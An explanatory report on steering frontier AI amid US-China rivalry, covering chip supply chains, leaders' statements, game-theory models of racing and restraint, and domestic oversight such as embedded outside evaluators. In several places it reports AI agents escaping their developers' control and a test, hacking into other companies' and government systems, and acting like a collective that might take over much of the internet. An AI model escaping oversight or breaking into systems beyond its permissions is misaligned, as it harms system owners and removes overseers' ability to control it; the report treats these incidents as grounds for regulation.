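# Leadership, coalitions and institutions for steering AI through great-power rivalry

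## The rivalry, the actors and three kinds of leadership

The United States and China are competing for the lead in artificial intelligence, and since the early 2020s governments, companies and researchers have proposed many plans for guiding the technology during this competition. Most of the plans concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. These are large neural networks trained on huge collections of text, images and code, and a single model can write software, analyse documents, answer questions or operate a computer for its user. American examples include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which compete with models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Capabilities improve so quickly that models from the 2024 frontier no longer count as frontier AI.

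In this debate, a great power is one of the two states with the strongest AI industries, the United States or China. A middle power, such as Canada or the Netherlands, cannot match either of them in AI but has markets, suppliers, expertise or diplomatic weight. Scholars disagree about which countries qualify. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, but Donald Trump's administration also uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so an official "SI dialogue" can cover any kind of AI. The White House said that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed to adopt the term, AFP reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

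### Why computing power is partly governable

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to build a frontier model. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs the model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Governments can control chips more easily than data and algorithms, which are information that anyone can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical goods, so a government can count them and license or forbid their sale, which it cannot do with an idea in a published paper. Training a frontier model also takes many thousands of chips, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town, and very few companies can make the chips.

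The supply chain also depends on unusually few suppliers. An advanced AI chip begins as a design, most often Nvidia's. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints the design onto silicon with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells commercially. TSMC then joins the chip to fast memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. American law applies to much of this chain because foreign suppliers rely on American parts and software.

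| Layer | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, Tencent | Mistral (France) |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Huawei, Cambricon | – |
| Chip manufacture | Intel; TSMC's plants in Arizona | SMIC | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) |
| Fast memory | Micron | CXMT | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) |
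| Chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Naura, AMEC | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |

China has companies at every layer of the supply chain, but they trail foreign competitors in the most advanced manufacturing and tooling. Its strongest leverage is further up the chain, in the rare earths and other minerals that electronics makers everywhere buy from it. Both governments have used their leverage. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford University forum on the May 2026 summit, one contributor described a partial truce in which Washington kept its strict export controls (legal limits on sales abroad) on the best chips and on advanced lithography but eased them for some AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, while Beijing suspended its controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026.

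A state that controls chips does not control everything that people do with them. For a time Washington let Chinese developers use advanced chips in data centres outside China, which critics called a loophole. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times column, defends the policy as a deliberate trade that drew Chinese customers away from China's own chip factories and gave the United States a possible view of the data passing through facilities in friendly countries. The column also mentions Chinese engineers who carried hard drives full of model software and training data through Southeast Asian airports. Their trips illustrate the problem that a model, once it exists, is information that people can carry across borders.

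A developer can also get round a chip shortage by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The same columnist cites a Reuters report that renewed American controls on chips and distillation had noticeably slowed Chinese progress within weeks. That is some evidence that the controls work, but a few weeks is a short time to judge by, and controls also give Chinese manufacturers a reason to catch up.

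### What there is to steer

"Steering" AI can mean at least four different things, and people who agree on one of them often disagree on the next.

The pace of development is the most disputed issue. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, led a call to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman joined him, as Financial Express recounted in *'China has no guardrails'*. Testing before release is a more modest aim. A developer or a state body checks a finished model for dangerous abilities, and developers have to slow down only for as long as the tests take. Military use is a separate issue, since a government could leave commercial AI alone and still promise to keep a person in charge of weapons. The last issue is who benefits from AI, which Chinese officials often raise. After the May summit the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries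 should ensure that AI serves "the common well-being of the international community", according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

One state cannot manage all of this alone, because several of the dangers cross borders. The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, in *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, listed those in play when the two leaders met in November 2026:

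- Hackers in one country can use a capable model to break into power grids, hospitals or banks in another.
- A model can help someone build a biological weapon, and an epidemic would spread whoever had started it.
- AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, can slip out of their developers' control and reach foreign systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked into websites that included an Australian government portal.
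- Armed forces that hand more decisions to AI leave their commanders less time to catch a false alarm.
- Governments can use AI for mass surveillance, including of people abroad.

The newspaper counts the first three as concerns Washington and Beijing share and the last two as possible flashpoints between them. This helps explain why talks between the two governments start with accidents and criminals and move only slowly to military issues.

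### What Washington and Beijing have declared

Each time Trump has refused to slow AI down, he has said that doing so would let China overtake the United States. He has been less consistent about measures short of a slowdown.

Scripps News reported in *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026) that Trump pushed back in September when the heads of the leading AI companies asked for more oversight. He phoned Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and said of the fear that AI would take over: "The whole thing is a hoax." Just before Xi's state visit later that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is". Yet Duster (2026), in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, had already reported for NPR on 13 September that he was not against some guardrails.

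So the November remark that Reuters reported under the headline *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) was less of a change than it seemed. Trump's party had just lost both houses of Congress when he gave CBS News the interview published as *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). He called the risks of AI manageable, said that he did not "mind guardrails" and offered to work with Democrats on them. His condition was that no rule should leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said "has no guardrails". His claim about China is wrong. China has had binding rules for public generative-AI services since August 2023, and developers must register many such services before release, although the rules deal more with content than with the dangers listed above.

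On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of SI. The next day, in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", and said of super intelligence that "it may be too super". The two statements are consistent if he objects to worldwide rules and accepts a deal between two governments, but he has not explained them. He gave no details of the guardrails' content, date or method of application, according to an NPR report published by KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). "Guardrails" could refer to testing, military use or something else, but nothing he has said suggests that it refers to the pace of development.

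In the summer, Xi called for AI to be "always under human control" and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. At the White House in September, he repeated the phrase and said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI for good. He took the same position in Shenzhen, and the Euronews article *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented him and Trump as opposites.

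They are closer on speed than that contrast suggests. A government can insist on human control and still build AI as fast as it can. Trump wrote in September that leaving AI where it is "is China's position also". Chinese officials have been less blunt. In May, Guo spoke of promoting "the development and governance of AI", with development first. The strongest Chinese warning so far came in mid-November from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports that the journal described an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of AI improvement, in which AI could acquire goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. But the article did not call for a slowdown,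 and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Chinese companies are not holding back either. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these firms have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they would see less danger in moving fast. The most natural reading of all this is that Beijing rejects a slowdown, but that reading rests partly on what Chinese officials leave out, so the evidence is weaker than Trump's open refusals.

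The two governments' agreement so far is narrower. It covers a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, which both governments confirmed in September, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and gives little more detail.

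### Three ways to lead

Someone has to turn declarations like these into rules, and three terms for the possible results recur in the debate. A coalition is a group of states, sometimes with companies, acting together for a common aim. It needs no headquarters and can dissolve when the aim is met. An institution is a lasting arrangement with its own rules and usually a staff and a budget. A regime is the whole body of rules, habits and institutions by which states govern one subject. For example, the countries that coordinate their export rules in the Nuclear Suppliers Group form a coalition, the International Atomic Energy Agency is an institution, and both belong to the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons.

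The political scientist Oran Young, in *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), asked why some attempts to create regimes succeed and others fail. Part of his answer was leadership, which he thought critical and poorly understood. He distinguished three forms of leadership, all exercised by individuals in institutional bargaining, the negotiations in which states try to settle lasting rules.

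**Structural leadership** turns material power into bargaining leverage. American officials used it in 2023 to get the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China. Both governments knew that their manufacturers depended on American technology. The United States has less leverage over China itself. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell the Chinese only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but he acknowledged that "China makes chips too." Disagreement within his cabinet also weakens American threats and offers when China can see it. According to KJZZ, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured chip sales to China, while Bessent takes a harder line.

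**Entrepreneurial leadership** relies on skill in framing issues, brokering deals and bringing parties together. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, exercised it in November 2023 when he convened governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. Britain could not match the United States or China in AI, yet officials from both countries attended and signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The declaration was not binding, which probably made it easier to sign.

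**Intellectual leadership** supplies the ideas that shape how others understand the problem. It is usually slow. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and for decades the phrase circulated mainly among a few researchers and writers. In 2026 it appeared in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. It is uncertain how much of Good's original idea came with it, since some Chinese readers take the term *Qiushi* used in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst".

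Young thought that much of the work of forming a regime happens where these kinds of leadership meet. In the autumn of 2026, one kind lacked the support of the others. Amodei had the idea of pacing the frontier and enough standing in his industry to win over two competitors, but he had no president willing to put American power behind it. Two months later Trump and Xi, who between them command most of the relevant power, announced joint guardrails but published nothing about what they would be.

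## Finding out what blocks cooperation

To work out the details of the joint guardrails, we first need to know why the two countries have not already restrained themselves, because the remedy depends on the reason. A government that would hold back if it trusted its rival needs reassurance, while one that would exploit its rival's restraint needs to expect a penalty. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this difference precise.

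### Two games with numbers

Suppose two states each choose between restraining their AI development and racing. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the state making the choice.

| The state's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will also hold back. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing while its rival holds back at 3, mutual racing at 2, and holding back alone at 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is therefore the better choice only when p is above 2/3. A state that puts the probability at 60% will race, even though it would prefer mutual restraint to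 any other outcome.

In a prisoner's dilemma, if the rival holds back with probability p, racing has an expected payoff of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, while restraint has one of 4p. Racing is better for every value of p, so reassurance doesn't help. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. A penalty can change that. If inspectors catch a racing state with probability d and it then loses F, racing against a restrained rival yields 5 − dF, so restraint can match or beat racing only if dF is at least 1. With a penalty of 4, the chance of detection must be at least 25%.

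With a penalty of 4, a 25% detection rate is the bare minimum, because the state must still be certain that its rival will hold back. As the expected penalty rises from 1 to 2, the confidence it needs falls from 100% to zero. At a detection rate of 37.5%, restraint is worthwhile if the rival is at least 50% likely to hold back, and at 50% detection, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. A moderate penalty therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the two governments still have to trust each other.

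### Which game the two states are in

Researchers disagree about which of the two games describes AI. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derived a condition that distinguishes them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, a state that accelerates development is more likely to build AGI first but puts both states at risk of disaster.

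Suppose a state values first place at 10 and second place at 4, and accelerating against a slower rival raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. The expected gain is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. If the state puts the harm from the added danger below 1.2, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it puts the harm higher, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing.

A philosophy teacher makes a similar calculation in the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, the states are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of disaster reaches 10%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it also raises the risk of war between the great powers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung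 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise concludes that cooperation is viable and better than racing.

The AI analyst Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the forum post quotes, made the opposing case in 2024. He argued that a state a few months behind could stay behind forever, so any arms-control deal would collapse as soon as one side feared that the other would break out of it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because fear of a breakout also makes states race in an assurance game, where better information can reduce that fear.

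In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled a race for superintelligence that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once the harm from a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. They add that a state far ahead may pause while its rival sees an opportunity and races.

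The paper also argues that governments and the public increasingly see the cost as high, citing open letters, polls of Americans and the founding of safety institutes. These are weak evidence of what Xi or Trump believes, and the model depends on leaders' beliefs. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the pause the paper defends.

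### More players, less knowledge, more rounds

Both games have two players, one round and known payoffs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows any number of teams. Each team has a capability, up to a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with a probability of one minus that team's safety level. All the teams feel the same enmity, e, towards one another. At 0 they do not mind who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

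When nobody knows anyone's capability, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams, or 1 if that is lower. If µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. Real risks will differ from these figures, but they suggest that mergers and better relations can make a race safer without a treaty.

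The model's most surprising result is that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when two teams know each other's capabilities. A leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Nicholas Emery-Xu and two colleagues qualified this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, finding that states compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart.

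Armstrong and colleagues also assume that everyone knows how much danger a shortcut adds. Nobody knows this for frontier AI, so two governments can look at the same evidence and rank the outcomes differently. Suppose Washington would rather race against a restrained rival than have both sides hold back, while Beijing would rather both held back. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, seeing this, will race too. Joint scientific work on the dangers could then do more for cooperation than a promise to hold back.

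Repetition usually makes cooperation easier. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that breaks a pause gains 1 in that round. If its rival then races forever, it loses 2 in every later round, so it has no reason to break the pause if it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But the game could end if someone reaches AGI. Abraham and colleagues therefore include the chance that nobody reaches AGI in a given round, and future punishment deters less as that chance falls. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) lets the shared risks build up over time and finds that this could also create conditions for cooperation.

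Companies build most AI, and a company's interests can differ from its state's. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed pace, and when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only racing is stable if the danger is low. If it is high, the firms pace themselves without government intervention. In between, both outcomes are stable, and a firm that slows down alone is worse off. The firms ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms took that harm into account. A state could therefore want restraint even when the danger is low enough that its own companies still race.

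### Distrust and the wish to stay ahead

Distrust prevents cooperation by pushing the estimated chance of the other side's restraint below the threshold. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) traces this distrust to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce a promise. Each side has also given the other reasons for distrust. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. Trump has said that China "has no guardrails", and a president who believes this will expect no restraint from Beijing.

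*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people who repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although the statistical support for this was weaker. The risk fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment is a loose guide to disasters that everyone would share. Still, it suggests that seeing a rival hold back may encourage restraint more than another warning about the danger would.

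Where distrust blocks cooperation, governments can reassure each other by explaining their rules, reporting accidents and starting with promises that are easy to check.

Reassurance fails if a state mainly wants to stay ahead of its rival, a problem political scientists call relative gains. In the assurance game, even a modest concern with the rival's gains is enough. Suppose a state subtracts some fraction of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth less than the original 4, while racing against a restrained rival is still worth 3, because that rival gets nothing. If the fraction is more than a quarter, racing is better even when the rival holds back, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

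There is good evidence that concern about relative position shapes American AI policy. Roberts and colleagues note that Washington introduced its chip controls to hinder China's AI development, and Trump accepts guardrails only if they do not leave the United States far behind China. Penalties can help, and so can terms that preserve each side's relative position. But a limit that holds both sides at their current levels suits the leader better than the follower, so the prospects for agreement depend heavily on the size of the American lead. It is also easier to start with subjects where neither side gains an advantage over the other, such as keeping biological weapons from terrorists.

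Hostility makes all this harder. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### Commercial interest and secrecy

Companies have money at stake in any limit on AI. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, cites figures showing that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% over the four years to 2025. It also says that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU's rules for the most general AI models because they worried about competitiveness. The industry's own bodies have done little to correct this. Roberts and colleagues note that Access Now, a digital-rights group, left the Partnership on AI in 2020 after concluding that it had failed to change its member companies' attitudes.

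In September 2026, several AI chiefs called for pacing frontier AI development, but critics quoted by Fudenberg and Koh suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the firms already in the lead. A company could both fear a disaster and like a rule that keeps newcomers out. Binding domestic rules are the remedy, because they let a company slow down without losing ground to a competitor at home.

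Secrecy makes promises harder to believe. Developers often have a more capable model internally than the one they sell. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer this gap lasts, the harder pacing is to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. At moderate levels of danger, pacing fails if the gap lasts beyond a certain length of time.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that openness is dangerous, but the teams in their model had made no agreement. Once rivals have an agreement, each needs to know whether the other is keeping it, and can learn that without a full account of the other's abilities. A confidential report to a regulator on a new internal model would serve this purpose better than publishing everything.

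### Weak bodies and fast technology

No existing international body could enforce a limit on frontier AI. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but when Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put it into practice. Technical standards bodies overlap, so a company can pick the one it likes best. Roberts and colleagues would rather coordinate these bodies than put a new one above them. They want to strengthen the regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge.

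They also point out that so few places can develop and regulate advanced AI that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to deal with the main risks. Weak international bodies are therefore a serious obstacle to worldwide rules but a smaller one to a deal between the United States and China.

Negotiators need terms that officials can revise without a new treaty, because agreements can take years and a limit drafted for this year's models may not cover next year's. The EU finished its AI Act in 2024 after years of negotiation, and treaties of the Council of Europe, Europe's human-rights organisation, have often been slow to win ratification. Faster safety research also helps. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it leads firms to pace themselves over a wider range of danger levels, but when the danger grows steadily with the gap, even very fast safety research does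 not rule out a race.

### Are enforceable agreements untenable?

Chatham House draws on several of these obstacles to argue that enforceable agreements are "politically untenable for both countries at present". In its view, the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty because it can regulate at home. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to training processes or to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The institute adds that international bodies are weak, companies outmatch their regulators and countries no longer agree on basic facts.

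The claim about the United States confuses what the government prefers with what is in its interest. An American law does not stop a Chinese model from helping hackers, and Trump says he fears restraint by one side alone. A binding agreement would address that fear better than a domestic rule would. Chatham House is right about his record, since he has tried to stop American states from regulating AI. But he has now promised joint guardrails, so his stated position has begun to change.

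The claim about China is plausible, and no American laboratory would want Chinese inspectors inspecting its model weights either. But the claim rules out only one kind of check, so it doesn't fully support Chatham House's conclusion. Inspectors could, for example, count chips without opening a model, and whether such methods would be good enough is a question about how to check compliance.

It also says that rivalry has brought talks on global AI governance "to a standstill". That is out of date for the two great powers, which agreed in September on a dialogue and an incident channel. Neither sets an enforceable limit, however.

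The institute illustrates the gap between companies and regulators by comparing the largest cloud companies' estimated $527 billion of capital spending in 2026 with the £100 million over two years that Britain gave its safety institute. The comparison is not quite fair, because testing a model costs far less than building one. Regulators' lack of access is the more serious problem. Many have to rely on what developers tell them and cannot compel a company to hand over its test results.

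Chatham House's point about facts is the weakest. It is based partly on falling trust in media and science within democracies, but two governments can agree on a few technical facts while their publics argue. Washington and Beijing already share a concern about AI agents that escape control. They may still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, which is the disagreement that matters in the games above.

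The remaining arguments make a good case that a treaty with intrusive inspections is unlikely soon. Chatham House also makes a separate suggestion, that lasting governance may come only after a crisis.

### What 1,041 documents have in common

Researchers at the University of Cambridge reached a more hopeful conclusion after spending two years analysing 1,041 policy documents. The documents covered a decade and came from international bodies including the UN, the OECD club of mostly rich countries, NATO, the African Union and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN. Turbov (2026) reports in *Beyond the AI arms race* that the researchers expected the documents to split along geopolitical lines but found agreement on aims: accountability for automated decisions, help for workers, data protection, security, and uses of AI in health and climate policy.

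The bodies differ on methods. For transparency, APEC's members rely on officials who approve AI-assisted decisions in advance, while ASEAN wants people to know when AI has affected a decision about them. Turbov calls such rules functionally equivalent, because either way people can examine and contest a decision. He argues that governments should stop asking partners for identical rules and instead ask whether a partner's rules serve the same purpose as their own.

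Turbov does not explain how the team chose or coded the documents, and he counts nine bodies but names eight. A larger problem is that bodies that need their members' consent tend to write aims that nobody opposes, so their documents can leave out disagreements about how to apply those aims. Roberts and colleagues note that every G20 member supports fairness in AI, but the EU's way of applying it involves banning facial recognition, while China permits, in the name of social stability, systems that recognise ethnicity.

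The study is useful evidence that governments can cooperate on health, climate or cybersecurity without first settling their rivalry. It has little bearing on Chatham House's main claim, because a shared wish for accountable AI does not show whether either great power would accept a limit on its most capable models.

### Is China in the same race?

Turbov's deeper complaint is about the word "race". He writes that Washington measures leadership by computing scale, market value and the test scores of frontier models, while Beijing looks at how deeply AI has entered public services and industry. Abraham and colleagues also mention evidence that the United States may be more focused on building frontier models and China on spreading their use.

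Chatham House describes a single contest for AGI or superintelligence. It cites Chinese AI investment, which was set to grow by 48% in 2025, to $98 billion. That shows competition, but the money could equally pay for putting AI into factories and hospitals. Chinese companies' stated plans are better evidence of such a contest. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and Zhipu wants its next model to train itself.

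On this evidence, some leading Chinese companies are racing towards more powerful AI, and the state supports the industry. It is much less certain whether Beijing itself is racing to build superintelligence first. The difference matters for the games because if China can gain nearly as much by adopting a technology second as by inventing it, it loses less by holding back at the frontier. In that case, it may also be glad to let the Americans race and copy the results.

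Roberts and colleagues argue that talk of an arms race erodes trust, and that some industry figures have used it to ask for more funding and less regulation. In an assurance game, a false belief that the other side is racing is enough to start a race.

### How an adviser could tell

To find out what blocks cooperation, it is better to change one condition and see whether a government's position changes than to rely on its speeches. A government that wants to stay ahead has good reason to say that it merely distrusts its rival.

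An adviser in Washington could respond to Trump's claim that China has no guardrails by showing him China's binding rules and a credible way to check any new promise. If Trump becomes more willing to accept limits, distrust was the main obstacle. If he instead asks who would be ahead in five years, the main obstacle is concern about relative gains, and more reassurance would not help. An adviser in Beijing could run the same test by asking whether China would accept a limit that preserved the American lead.

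If a government drops a proposal soon after its companies object, with no new information about the rival, the obstacle is probably commercial interest at home. The adviser should also compare what company heads say about pacing with what their lobbyists say about a particular bill.

The other obstacles show up in the details of a negotiation. If the two sides agree on a limit and then argue over who may enter a laboratory, the obstacle is secrecy. If they also agree on the checks but cannot find anyone they both trust to carry them out, they need a better institution. If they keep reopening a text because new models no longer fit its definitions, AI is changing too fast for the negotiations to keep up.

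As of early December 2026, Trump's statements suggest that his main obstacle to cooperation is concern about relative gains, followed closely by distrust. Beijing's position is harder to judge because its officials have said so little about what limits they would accept. An adviser would learn more from a draft of the joint guardrails than from another summit, since each side would have to object to specific terms.

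## Binding companies and equipping regulators at home

If Trump and Xi ever write down their joint guardrails, each will have to make his country's companies obey them. Trump would struggle to do that today because Congress has passed no law that lets an official stop a laboratory from training or releasing a dangerous model, and Washington learns about unreleased models mostly from the companies that build them. To make a credible promise abroad, a government has to know what its developers are doing and have the power to test and block their models. It also has to make sure that a company that holds back doesn't lose business to a less cautious competitor.

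### What the companies have offered

Some of the pressure for such powers comes from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories, who included senior executives, wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Fortune, 2026).

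The letter was easy to support because it did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI blogger thezvi quotes a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and offered to contribute to work led by the American government. Altman had his own reasons, as OpenAI's agents had just escaped a test and broken into other companies' systems. He told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

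Amodei asked for more in September. In 2023, he now argues, a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He changed his mind about speed for two reasons: AI had begun to accelerate the development of its successors, and the agents that attacked other companies had behaved like a devoted collective. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, therefore proposed a plan in three steps:

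1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under the plan's "pacing," companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon made a matching pledge.

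### Six outsiders with company laptops

Amodei borrowed the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The argument for them is that they can read a developer's confidential material and publish a conclusion. The developer can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what the evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands.

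On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving outside evaluators inside access, beginning with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

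Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Shortly before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with banking weakens Anthropic's case. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, backed by decades of practice. Krell also expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that an employee's access brings. thezvi, in *On Dario’s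 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but concludes that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, mainly because each has intellectual property to protect.

Krell is right about a general audit, but a small team can still check a narrow promise, such as a company's promise to keep a new model out of its research for a fixed number of days, and negotiators will care more about such promises. METR has also shown that outsiders can produce figures a regulator would want. In November it published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

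The bigger difficulty is that evaluators need something definite to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most companies hedged important actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so evaluators cannot show that a company has broken its commitments to take them.

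### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

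Anthropic's argument is sound by the logic of the games above, but the new condition defeats much of the pledge's purpose. Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, which is also when the promise no longer applies. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that building AI safely was impossible. Anthropic alone would make that judgement, and thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find out that it was wrong.

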